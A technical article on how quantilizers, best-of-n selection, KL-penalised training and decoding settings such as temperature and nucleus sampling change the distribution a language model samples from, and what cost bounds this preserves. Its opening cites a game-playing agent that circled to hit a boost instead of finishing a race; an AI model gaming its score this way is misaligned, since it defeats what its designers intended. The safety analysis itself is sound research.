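# Decoding settings, post-training and the distribution a language model actually samples from

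## What does a quantilizer's cost bound promise, and relative to what?

A language model is a neural network that takes a string of text and computes a probability for each token that could come next. A token is a short unit of text, often a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. To write an answer, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the string and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. For example, a three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has probability 0.02. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives this product for any model that generates text from left to right.

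Developers train these networks in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns only to predict the next token of a very large corpus, and the result is a pretrained model. Post-training is all the training that follows. In supervised fine-tuning, the network continues to predict tokens, but in example answers the developer has selected. Preference training raises the probability of answers that human or automated judges preferred to the alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) treats all these steps as one activity, improving a starting distribution. Each step changes the probabilities, so a pretrained model and the chat model built from it assign different probabilities to the same text.

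Some proposals in AI safety research depend on a distribution of this kind. They address a common failure in which a system that searches for the highest score tends to find cases where the score doesn't reflect what the designer intended. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, cites a program trained on a boat-racing game that circled endlessly to hit a single boost instead of finishing the race.

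### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a remedy in *Quantilizers*, a paper for a 2016 workshop. Her agent picks at random among the good actions instead of taking the best one. It needs a base distribution over actions, a score for each action, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The agent ranks the actions from highest score to lowest, goes down the list until their combined base probability reaches q, and draws from that top portion in proportion to the base probabilities. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the work, gives the example of a base that weights actions by how likely a human is to perform them. At q = 1 the agent samples from the base, and as q shrinks towards 0 it comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action the base can produce.

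The bound covers costs that the score leaves out. For any non-negative cost function, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of sampling from the base. The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most ten times that of the base, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most a hundred times. The result is attractive because the designer does not have to know the cost function.

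The proof takes a few lines. Write b(a) for the base probability of action a and π(a) for the probability that the agent takes it. The cost bound is

Σ π(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ b(a)·c(a), for every c ≥ 0.

This holds exactly when π(a) ≤ b(a)/q for every action, that is, when no density ratio π(a)/b(a) exceeds 1/q. If every action is within this limit, each term on the left is at most 1/q times the matching term on the right, because c(a) is never negative, and so the same is true of the sums. If some action a* exceeds the limit, the bound fails for the cost function that assigns 1 to a* and 0 to every other action, because the agent's expected cost, π(a*), is then more than 1/q times the base's expected cost, b(a*).

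A quantilizer never gives an action more probability than the limit, b(a)/q. Every action above the cut-off gets exactly b(a)/q, and the action that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability, which Carey shows is no more than its own b(a)/q. No other distribution within the limit can score higher on average, because the quantilizer gives the top action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next, until the probabilities add up to one.

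Suppose a system picks one of four replies to a customer's complaint, with predicted satisfaction as the score and q = 0.25.

| Reply | Score | Base probability | Quantilizer | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund | 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 |
| Partial refund | 6 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3 |
| Apology | 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Link to help page | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The top quarter of the base distribution contains all of the full refund's 0.10 probability and 0.15 of the partial refund's 0.20. Dividing by 0.25 gives the quantilizer's probabilities, 0.40 and 0.60. The expected score rises from 3.5 to 7.6. If a full refund carries a cost of 50 that the score ignores, the expected cost rises from 5 under the base to 20 under the quantilizer, exactly the fourfold increase that the bound allows. A maximiser would always choose the full refund, so its expected cost would be 50. If the help page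 carried the hidden cost instead, the quantilizer would avoid it. The factor 1/q covers the worst case for where the cost falls.

### Best-of-n as an approximate quantilizer

Best-of-n sampling is the closest thing to a quantilizer in wide use with language models. It draws n answers from the model, rates them with a scoring model, and keeps the highest-rated one. The final answer can be a given text y only if at least one of the n draws was y, which has probability at most n·b(y). The density ratio is therefore at most n for every text, so best-of-n has the same cost bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

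*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact distribution of best-of-n answers, assuming that no two answers tie. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the base scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ. Since F(y) − F⁻(y) = b(y), the base probability of y, this difference equals b(y) times a sum of n terms, none above 1. For a rare answer near the top of the ranking, all n terms are close to 1, so best-of-n returns it with nearly n times its base probability.

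With the four replies and n = 4, best-of-n returns them with probabilities of about 0.34, 0.42, 0.21 and 0.03. The expected score is 6.6, one point below the quantilizer's 7.6 under the same guarantee, because best-of-n leaves some probability on poor replies. But it is easy to run, since it needs only samples and scores and doesn't have to locate the cut-off.

The guarantee loosens in proportion to n, which fits the experimental evidence. On grade-school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy first rose with n and then fell, while the scoring model's ratings of the chosen answers kept rising. They also prove that, for some scoring models, such a decline must occur once n is large enough. A cost bound of n is compatible with this decline. It limits how fast the damage can grow as one draws more candidates, but does not establish whether a larger n is worth using.

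### Training with a KL penalty

Selection among samples leaves the network as it was. Reinforcement learning changes it, and there developers commonly restrain the change with a penalty. They freeze a copy of the model, the reference model, and train for

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ ref),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/ref(y)) over answers drawn from the trained model π. The coefficient β sets the price of departure. Beirami and colleagues give the known solution: the best distribution is

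π*(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute π* into the objective and collect terms. The result is β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first part does not depend on π, and the second reaches its highest value, zero, only when π equals π*.

The formula also limits the density ratio. For any answer y, the ratio is exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z is the reference model's average of exp(r/β). Z is at least exp(r_min/β), so the ratio is at most exp((r_max − r_min)/β). An answer with the highest reward comes close to this limit when the reference model puts nearly all of its probability on answers with the lowest reward. With a reward range of 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

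So a penalised model at its optimum has a cost bound, but with an enormous multiple. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues on such grounds that the KL penalty is too weak. It adds a second penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the density ratio itself, whereas KL averages its logarithm. The largest ratio at the optimum then grows only like 1 + (reward range)/β, up to a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, the ratio in the same example is 11 instead of 22,000. Both figures describe the ideal solution, which training only approximates, so a network that has not converged may exceed the limit on a particular answer.

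### The largest ratio and the average ratio

A quantilizer limits the largest density ratio, whereas a KL constraint limits the average log ratio. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) relates the two through the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α and equals KL at order 1 and the logarithm of the largest ratio at infinite order. The divergence never falls as the order rises, so a cap of 1/q on the largest ratio also caps KL at ln(1/q). For a quantilizer whose cut-off falls exactly between two actions, the divergence is ln(1/q) at every order. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) bounds the divergence for best-of-n at each order, and the bound tends to log n as the order goes to infinity, which agrees with the maximum ratio of n.

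The implication runs one way only. The four replies show it already, with β = 2 for the penalised optimum and the base as its reference:

| | Quantilizer, q = 0.25 | Best-of-4 | KL-penalised, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of full refund | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Largest density ratio | 4 | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| KL from the base, in nats | 1.21 | 0.59 | 1.21 |
| Expected score | 7.6 | 6.6 | 8.5 |
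| Expected cost, if a full refund costs 50 | 20 | 17 | 36 |

The quantilizer and the penalised optimum have the same KL divergence from the base, but the quantilizer multiplies the cost by 4 and the penalised optimum by 7.1. The gap is modest here because the probability of an action with base probability 0.10 can grow at most tenfold.

At a fixed KL from the base model, an expected cost can rise without limit if it falls on rare enough outputs. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider a model that behaves like its base most of the time and produces one particular output x in a small fraction α of cases. When α is small but far above the base probability b(x), the KL is roughly α·log(α/b(x)). If the base produces x once in a billion draws and the new model produces it once in a hundred, the KL is about 0.15 nats. A quantilizer with the same KL would have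 q ≈ 0.86 and could raise no expected cost by more than 16 per cent, but in this model a cost that falls only on x rises ten-million-fold. The KL stays small because it takes the logarithm of that increase and weights it by the one-in-a-hundred chance of producing x.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, give the usual defence of the KL constraint, which is that outcomes that are very unlikely under the base stay very unlikely. This is partly right, since making the billion-to-one output nearly certain would take a KL divergence of about 20.7 nats. But the divergence required grows only with the logarithm of the output's rarity, and even a 1% chance of a disastrous output is worrying.

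A KL limit does constrain a cost if we know something about that cost in advance. If the cost can't exceed a ceiling C, Pinsker's inequality, which Mroueh applies to bounded rewards, limits the increase in expected cost to C·√(KL/2). At 0.15 nats, that allows an increase of 0.27·C, even if the base's own expected cost is only a billionth of C. Kwa and colleagues prove a related result that doesn't need a ceiling. If a quantity is light-tailed under the base, meaning that its extreme values become rarer at least exponentially fast, a KL limit also limits its average. If the quantity is heavy-tailed, a model can raise the average arbitrarily high while keeping the KL arbitrarily close to zero. They examined the scores of two open reward models and found them broadly consistent with light tails. This is reassuring about the scores, but it is little evidence about the costs that the scores omit,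 which are the costs a cost bound is meant to limit.

The two-way proof above shows that the bound holds for every non-negative cost if and only if the largest ratio of the agent's probability to the base's is limited. An online note, *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, connects this limit to training. An agent that maximises its score minus a penalty on the Rényi divergence of infinite order is a quantilizer, whereas at lower orders it may give some actions far more probability than the base does. For text, the limit must apply to the ratio for the whole answer, and limits on single steps multiply, as *SPoRt* (2025) proves for sequences of actions.

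### What the bound takes as given

The bound is a multiple of the base distribution's expected cost, so it is low only if that expected cost is low, which someone has to establish separately. Prinster and colleagues start from a policy already known to keep risk within limits. They record losses on its outputs and use them to choose how large a density ratio a new policy may have, so that expected loss stays below a level the user has set. This limits risk to a specific level, whereas Taylor's theorem limits it only to a multiple of the base's, but it works only for losses that someone can observe and record. Taylor's theorem also covers harms nobody thought to measure, though for those, users have to trust that the base's expected cost is low.

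Carey makes the assumption explicit in the theorem. Let k be an upper bound on the base's average loss from effects the score omits, and suppose those effects can only be harmful. The quantilizer's true performance is then at least its expected score minus k/q. In the refund example, this guarantee is 7.6 − 4k, compared with 3.5 − k for plain sampling from the base. The quantilizer has the better guarantee only when k is below about 1.37. With the hidden cost of 50 used earlier, k was 5, so plain sampling would have been the safer choice.

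The restriction to harmful effects matters because a quantilizer can lose the benefits that offset a base's harms. Suppose the link to the help page brings an unscored benefit of 12.5, because customers learn to solve the problem themselves. The unscored effects of the base now average zero, since 0.40 × 12.5 offsets 0.10 × 50. The quantilizer drops the help page and quadruples the refunds, for an average loss of 20. A base therefore doesn't count as low-harm just because its harms and benefits cancel out. MIRI listed this weakness at the outset, noting that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

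The other premise is that the system samples from the base distribution named in the bound. Carey's experiments, on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, did not fully meet this premise. The quantilizers learned from recorded demonstrations without access to the distribution that produced them, and the trained networks only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes. The quantilizers beat the pure optimisers in all three tasks, but in the pinball game, the only task where the theorem applied, they did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

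Suppose the program that draws the replies produces a full refund with probability 0.20, but the designer has recorded 0.10. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 run on those draws offers the refund with probability 0.80. This is four times the actual probability, as the bound allows, but eight times the recorded one. The designer's bound is therefore wrong by a factor of two, and nothing in the selection step reveals the error. The same mistake is easy to make with a language model. If b stands for the pretrained model but the answers come from a post-trained chat model with altered sampling settings, then 1/q multiplies the expected cost of the chat model under those settings, whatever that cost may be.

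## What do temperature and nucleus sampling do to the model's probabilities?

Before drawing each token, a program usually adjusts the network's probabilities with simple arithmetic controlled by the decoding settings. This changes the distribution the tokens come from but not the network. If a cost bound uses the network's original probabilities as its base distribution, the settings introduce another density ratio, which can be very large over a long answer.

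### The settings

Write p(v) for the probability that the network gives to token v after the text so far, and s(v) for the probability with which the program actually draws it. Temperature is a positive number T that reshapes the whole list of probabilities:

s(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ p(u)^(1/T),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. At T = 1 nothing changes. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens, and a temperature above 1 narrows them. As T falls towards 0, all the probability moves to the single most likely token. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding, and it involves no chance at all.

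Truncation removes tokens instead of reshaping the list. The program keeps a set S of the most likely tokens, whose total probability is p(S), and rescales:

s(v) = p(v) / p(S) if v is in S, and 0 otherwise.

Three rules for choosing S are common, and Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, define them side by side:

- Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens.
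- Nucleus sampling, or top-p, goes down the list from the most likely token and stops as soon as the total probability reaches p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) introduced nucleus sampling. Holtzman and colleagues found that searching for the most probable continuation produced dull, repetitive text, while sampling from the full distribution produced text that became incoherent. They attributed the incoherence to the tail of the distribution, the many thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together hold a noticeable share of the probability. A long text will eventually include an odd token from the tail, which then becomes part of the context for everything after it. A fixed k handles this poorly because the number of sensible continuations varies.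 One token may fit after "The capital of France is", and hundreds after "She opened the box and found". Nucleus sampling keeps fewer tokens in the first case than in the second.

Min-p is newer, and its benefits are in dispute. In the 2025 conference paper *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen and colleagues reported that it produced better and more varied text than top-p, especially at high temperatures. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch challenged this the same year in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*. They reanalysed the original human ratings and found that the ratings did not support the claim. In their own benchmark runs, min-p had no consistent advantage when they tried the same number of settings for each method. For open models, Wang and colleagues give top-p 0.95 with top-k 20, a fairly mild truncation, as an example of commonly cited settings.

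### The density ratio for one token

In truncation, the simplest case, every token in the kept set S has the density ratio 1/p(S), and every other token has the ratio 0. Nucleus sampling keeps at least p of the probability, so its ratio is at most 1/p, or 1.11 at p = 0.9. For a single token, it is in effect a quantilizer with q = p that uses the token's own probability as the score, except that nucleus sampling keeps all of the probability of the token at the cut-off, which makes the ratio slightly smaller.

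Top-k has no such fixed limit. If the network spread its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens, top-k with k = 20 would keep 0.02% of it and multiply the probability of each token it kept by 5,000. Under min-p, the limit depends on m, the probability of the top token. The set S always contains that token, so p(S) is at least m and the ratio is at most 1/m.

The same limit holds for low temperatures. The density ratio of token v is p(v)^(1/T − 1) / Σ p(u)^(1/T). When T is below 1, the exponent in the numerator is positive, so the ratio is largest for the top token, whose probability is m. The sum in the denominator includes that token's own term, m^(1/T), so the ratio is at most m^(1/T − 1) / m^(1/T) = 1/m. Greedy decoding reaches this limit because it raises the top token's probability from m to 1.

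Wang and colleagues call a sampler sharper than the model if the density ratio never falls as a token's probability under the model rises. Top-k, top-p, min-p and temperatures below 1 all fit this definition, as does a temperature below 1 followed by truncation. Under a sharper sampler, no token has a larger ratio than the top token. Because the top token's probability cannot exceed 1, no ratio can exceed 1/m, where m is the model's probability for that token. So although these settings can make a likely token certain, they cannot make a one-in-a-million token common.

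Temperatures above 1 can make rare tokens many times more likely. The ratio of a token's new probability to its original probability p is proportional to p^(1/T − 1). This exponent is negative when T is above 1, so the ratio is largest for the rarest token and grows without limit as p shrinks. Suppose one token has probability 0.9 and 100,000 others have one in a million each, for a total of 10%. At T = 1.5, the common token's weight before normalization is 0.9^(2/3), or about 0.93. Each rare token's weight is only 0.0001, but together their weights add up to 10, so their share of the probability rises from 10% to about 91%. Each rare token becomes about nine times as likely. A token that started at one in 10^15 would become about 9,000 times as likely.

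| Setting | Probability of the common token | Its density ratio | Largest ratio of any rare token |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no truncation | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| T = 0.7 | 0.9997 | 1.11 | 0.003 |
| Greedy | 1 | 1.11 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 20 | 0.99998 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.947 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 1 | 1.11 | 0 |
| T = 1.5 | 0.085 | 0.09 | 9.1 |
| T = 1.5, then top-p 0.95 | 0.090 | 0.10 | 9.6 |
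| T = 1.5, then min-p 0.1 | 1 | 1.11 | 0 |

The last two rows show why min-p's advocates emphasise high temperatures. Nucleus sampling after the temperature step still keeps about 94,500 of the 100,000 rare tokens, because it keeps adding tokens until their probabilities total 95%, and most of the probability is now in the tail. Min-p compares each rare token's probability with the common token's and drops all the rare tokens. This example favours min-p by construction, and real distributions rarely separate common and rare tokens so clearly.

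The rows also show that the limit of 1/p is relative to the distribution that enters the truncation step. With T = 1.5 and p = 0.95, the temperature step multiplies a token's probability by 9.1, and truncation then multiplies it by at most 1.05. The total change from the network's own probability is the product of the two factors.

### From one token to a whole answer

A cost usually attaches to a complete answer, not to a single token, and over an answer the tokens' density ratios multiply.

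Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 can therefore multiply the probability of a 1,000-token answer by at most (1/0.9)^1000, or about 6 × 10^45. This factor is too large to give a useful bound on expected harm. If the harm from an answer has a ceiling, the bound is lower than that ceiling only when the expected harm under the model's original probabilities is less than about one part in 6 × 10^45 of it.

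The limit assumes that truncation removes a full tenth of the probability at every step, which is far from typical. A model often assigns nearly all the probability to one token. When Wang and colleagues sampled a 9-billion-parameter model with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95, the top token alone exceeded the top-p threshold at 60% of positions. With a 2-billion-parameter model and the same settings, truncation kept 99% of the probability on average. If it keeps exactly 99% at each of 1,000 steps, the ratio is (1/0.99)^1000, or about 23,000.

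A text that stays inside the kept set throughout has its probability multiplied by 1/0.99 a thousand times, a factor of about 23,000, and any other text has probability zero. This factor is much smaller than 10^45, but it is as large as the worst-case multiple for best-of-n with n = 23,000, and it applies to every answer the program can produce rather than only a few. Without truncation, only about one in 23,000 sampled texts of this length would stay inside the kept set, and the rest would contain at least one token that truncation forbids.

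There is usually no reason to think truncation makes the expected harm 23,000 times larger. When truncation keeps the same share of the probability at every step, it gives the same distribution as sampling from the untruncated network and discarding every answer that contains a token that truncation forbids. The expected harm then depends on whether the remaining answers are better or worse than the discarded ones. Truncation reduces harm that comes from stray tokens, such as a garbled drug name or a wrong digit in a dose, perhaps to zero, but it barely changes harm unrelated to rare tokens.

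The full increase occurs when a harm depends on the absence of rare tokens. Suppose a model is stuck repeating one sentence, with a 1% chance at each step of sampling a token that would break the loop. Without truncation, the loop lasts for 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 cases. If truncation removes the tokens that would break it, the loop never ends. A cost that arises only from very long loops, such as a bill for computing time, then rises by the full factor. The cost bound covers both this case and the harmless ones, so telling them apart requires measuring costs with truncation switched on.

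Taylor described the same multiplication for quantilizers. In her example, an agent plays two separate games, naming a number between 0 and 1 in each and receiving that number as its score. The base distribution is uniform. If the agent quantilizes each game separately with q = 1/8, both numbers are always above 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair once in 64 tries on average, so if only these pairs cause harm, the expected harm becomes 64 times as high. If the agent quantilizes both games as one decision with the same q, it draws from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. These make up an eighth of the base distribution, so the expected harm of any kind can become at most 8 times as high.

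Separate quantilization keeps the eightfold limit if the total cost is the sum of the two choices' costs. The limit fails when the harm comes from the combination of choices, and Taylor gives an extreme example. A trading system buys or sells one share every minute, and each is equally likely under the base distribution. Another computer happens to record the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million trades, runs the file as a program. If the system's trades spell out a dangerous program, no single trade was more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, but the whole sequence was 2 to the power of one million times as likely.

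Text resembles the second case more than the first. A computer program or a set of instructions can be harmful even if each of its tokens is harmless on its own. The problem remains even when harm can be added up token by token, as in a count of insults, because the settings change the early part of an answer and the network computes the later probabilities from that changed beginning.

Selection multiplies these ratios. In the example where truncation keeps 99% of the probability at each of 1,000 tokens, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that selects from the truncated draws is guaranteed to make no output more than about 230,000 times as likely as it is under the untruncated network.

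### Sharpening whole answers: the power distribution

Since low temperature raises each token's probability to a power, one might expect it to do the same to whole answers. It does not. The distribution that does so is called the power distribution:

π_α(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α,

where y is a complete answer, the sum runs over all complete answers, and α is an exponent above 1. Temperature 1/α uses the same exponent, but it rescales the probabilities to sum to one at every token. The power distribution rescales only once, after comparing complete answers.

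*Sharpen without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference with a vocabulary of two tokens, a and b, and two-token answers. The first token is a with probability 0.6. After a, the next token is a with probability 0.9. After b, both tokens are equally likely.

| Answer | Model | Temperature 1/2 | Power distribution, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.54 | 0.684 | 0.777 |
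| ab | 0.06 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| ba | 0.20 | 0.154 | 0.107 |
| bb | 0.20 | 0.154 | 0.107 |
| Total starting with b | 0.40 | 0.308 | 0.213 |

At the first token, temperature 1/2 squares the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 to get 0.36 and 0.16, which gives b a probability of 0.16/0.52, or 0.308. The power distribution instead squares the probabilities of the four complete answers. The two answers that start with b contribute 0.04 each to a sum of 0.3752, which gives b a probability of 0.08/0.3752, or 0.213. The token b loses more under the power distribution because its probability is split between two answers, neither of which is likely.

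Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that sampling each token at low temperature differs from sampling whole answers from the power distribution. Under the power distribution, a next token's weight is the sum of p(y)^α over all answers y that continue from it. Low temperature instead sums p(y) over those answers and then raises the total to the power α. The two weights differ whenever a token has more than one possible continuation, so low temperature can favour a token that leads to many unlikely answers over one that leads to a single likely answer.

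The density ratio of an answer under the power distribution is p(y)^(α−1) divided by the sum of p(y′)^α. By the same argument as for tokens, this ratio is largest for the most likely answer and is at most 1 divided by that answer's probability. In the example, the limit is 1/0.54, or 1.85, and the actual maximum is 1.44. For long answers the limit is again very large, because even the most likely text of 1,000 tokens usually has a tiny probability.

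### What power sampling achieved

Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly for a real model, because that requires a sum over every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution known only up to a constant. Their program writes a block of text, picks a random position in the text so far, and regenerates everything after that position. It accepts the new version with a probability that depends on the ratio of the new and old versions' probabilities, each raised to the power α, with a correction for how likely the program is to propose each version. The unknown sum cancels out of the ratio. The program repeats this several times before moving on to the next block.

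They used α = 4 and compared the results with plain sampling, low-temperature sampling, and models trained on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with a single answer per problem on MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems) and HumanEval (164 programming tasks).

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval |
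|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 40.0 | 21.3 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 47.8 | 58.5 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 50.8 | 73.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 40.6 | 13.4 |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on programming, without changing the network. But low temperature alone accounts for most of the gain. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 19.4 points, compared with 25.2 for power sampling. To gain the other 5.8 points, power sampling generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

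Later methods are faster. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) generates many candidate answers in parallel at temperature 1/α. Each candidate has a weight that corrects for the difference between low-temperature sampling and the power distribution. At every token, the program multiplies the weight by the sum of p(v)^α over the vocabulary, which is close to 1 when one token has nearly all the probability and close to 0 when the probability is spread over many tokens. When a few candidates hold most of the total weight, the program copies them and discards those with little weight. On MATH500, this method scored 76.1% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and took 1.46 times as long as ordinary sampling, whereas Metropolis–Hastings took 18 times as long.

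Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues trained the network itself to imitate such a sampler. At temperature 1, their trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 73.3% of a sample of MATH500 problems with a single answer, up from 50.3% before training. A model sampled at temperature 1 with no truncation may therefore still be sharpened, because training can build the sharpening into its weights. The imitation was partial in a series of runs with a smaller model, where the target exponent was 4 but the exponent that best fit the trained model's token probabilities never exceeded about 2.

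### Do the samplers reach their target?

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that the existing samplers do not draw from the power distribution at any realistic computing budget. When they ran the parallel method with 64 candidates, the weights became so uneven within 64 tokens of each reset that only about 8 candidates still mattered. By the end, all the candidates descended from 6 distinct beginnings. Changing α had little effect on how probable the final answers were, whereas a working sampler would give more probable answers as α rose. The Metropolis–Hastings version had a similar fault. At high α it rarely accepted a change unless the new text was more probable, so it moved towards likely text and then stayed there.

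If the samplers only search for likely text, a simpler search should do as well. Talwar and colleagues tested this by generating 16 answers at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeping the 4 most probable beginnings and copying them. With the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, this search solved 70.0% of MATH500, against 70.6% for the parallel power sampler. With the instruction-tuned version, both solved 76.9%. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the simpler search did worse than the power sampler on all three models, but best-of-n, scored by average log probability per token, did slightly better than the power sampler on all three.

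They also trained models to match the power distribution directly. This gave the best results of any method on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, with 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, but it did not beat the parallel sampler on mathematics with Phi-3.5-mini. On the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B it failed completely, producing answers that were too short, because the power distribution itself favors short answers. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so short answers tend to be the most probable, and raising probabilities to the fourth power increases their advantage. The approximate samplers avoided this problem because they did not match the power distribution exactly.

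Density ratios computed from the formula for π_α therefore do not apply to the program as it actually runs. Best-of-n, however, still makes any output at most n times as likely as it is in a single one of its low-temperature draws.

Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, raise a different objection, which would apply even to a perfect sampler. Many systems generate several answers and return the most common one. Suppose three different lines of reasoning, each with probability 0.2, lead to the right answer, and one line with probability 0.3 leads to a wrong one. The right answer wins by 0.6 to 0.3. Raising each line's probability to the fourth power gives the three correct lines a combined weight of 0.0048 and the wrong line a weight of 0.0081, so the wrong answer wins.

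Yang and colleagues found losses of this kind in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The largest loss was 18.5 percentage points, when a 4-billion-parameter model fell from 34.1% to 15.7% on a set of olympiad mathematics problems. Their main experiment reweighted eight ordinary samples per problem by their probabilities, rather than drawing new samples from the power distribution. With so few samples, one highly probable answer can outweigh all the others, so the experiment may overstate the harm that true power sampling would do. This limitation doesn't affect the arithmetic of the example. Sharpening favors the most probable single text, which doesn't always reach the most common conclusion.

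### When training uses truncated samples

Decoding settings can also change the network permanently when they are used during reinforcement learning. For each question, the training program compares a group of answers and gives each one an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average. The program then makes tokens more likely if they are in answers with a positive advantage and less likely if they are in answers with a negative one. This calculation assumes that the answers came from the network's own distribution, which is false if the program drew them with truncation but computes the update from untruncated probabilities.

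The error is easy to work out for one position. The network computes a raw score for every token and turns the scores into probabilities. When the program draws a token with advantage A, a training step changes the raw score of each token v in proportion to A·(1 − p(v)) if v was the token drawn and to −A·p(v) if it was not. Averaged over draws from s, the change is proportional to

A · (s(v) − p(v)).

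If s equals p, this is zero, so an advantage that is the same for every token has no effect on average. Under truncation it is not zero. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and top-p at 0.9 removes the last one. The program then draws the other two with probabilities 0.667 and 0.333. A constant positive advantage raises their scores in proportion to 0.067 and 0.033 and lowers the third token's score in proportion to 0.1, even though the third token was never sampled and there is no evidence about it. A constant negative advantage does the reverse and makes the third token more likely.

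These pushes often don't cancel. The advantages within a group add up to zero over answers, but many training programs sum over tokens instead. Wrong answers are often longer, particularly when answers that hit the length limit count as failures, so negative advantages cover more tokens than positive ones. The net effect is a flatter distribution with a larger tail. Truncation then removes more of the probability, which widens the gap between s and p and makes the next push stronger.

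Wang and colleagues observed this in the 2-billion-parameter model, with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95. When over-length answers counted as failures, accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell from about 46% to 28% after 25 training steps and to zero after 50. When the program left those answers out of the update, the distribution steadily narrowed. Without top-k or top-p truncation, the two rules gave almost the same result in short runs. The effect therefore came from a mismatch between sampling and scoring, and the rule for over-length answers determined its direction.

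The usual correction for samples from the wrong distribution fails under truncation. It multiplies each sampled token's contribution by p(v)/s(v), the model's probability divided by the sampler's. Under truncation, this factor is p(S), the kept share of the probability, for every token the program can draw. When the kept share is about 0.99, the correction shrinks the error by about 1%, and Wang and colleagues measured that 98% of the difference between the two rules remained. Reweighting the tokens that were drawn cannot make up for tokens that are never drawn. Temperature is easier to correct for because it leaves every token possible, and the training program can remove the mismatch by applying the same temperature when it computes the update.

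Training can correct for truncation by scoring tokens with the same truncated distribution they were sampled from. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one way to do this. DeepSeek wanted truncation during training because it keeps extremely unlikely tokens from becoming training targets. Its program records which tokens truncation kept at each step and applies the same mask to the network being trained. The update then uses the sampler's exact probabilities, p(v)/p(S), so the average push from a constant advantage is zero. DeepSeek reports that top-p sampling with this mask helped models keep to one language in their answers, but gives no figures for the mask's effect. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes an earlier form of masking, which limited the network to a top-p set computed from a slightly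 older copy of itself.

Wang and colleagues tested a close equivalent, in which the training program recomputes the kept set from the network's own probabilities. In the 2-billion-parameter model, this removed nearly all of the difference between the two rules for long answers. They also trained the 9-billion-parameter model for ten more steps, starting from 78.7% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 75.3% with uncorrected truncation and rose to 84.2% with the correction. Part of that gain may be recovery from the 20 steps of uncorrected training that the starting model had already gone through.

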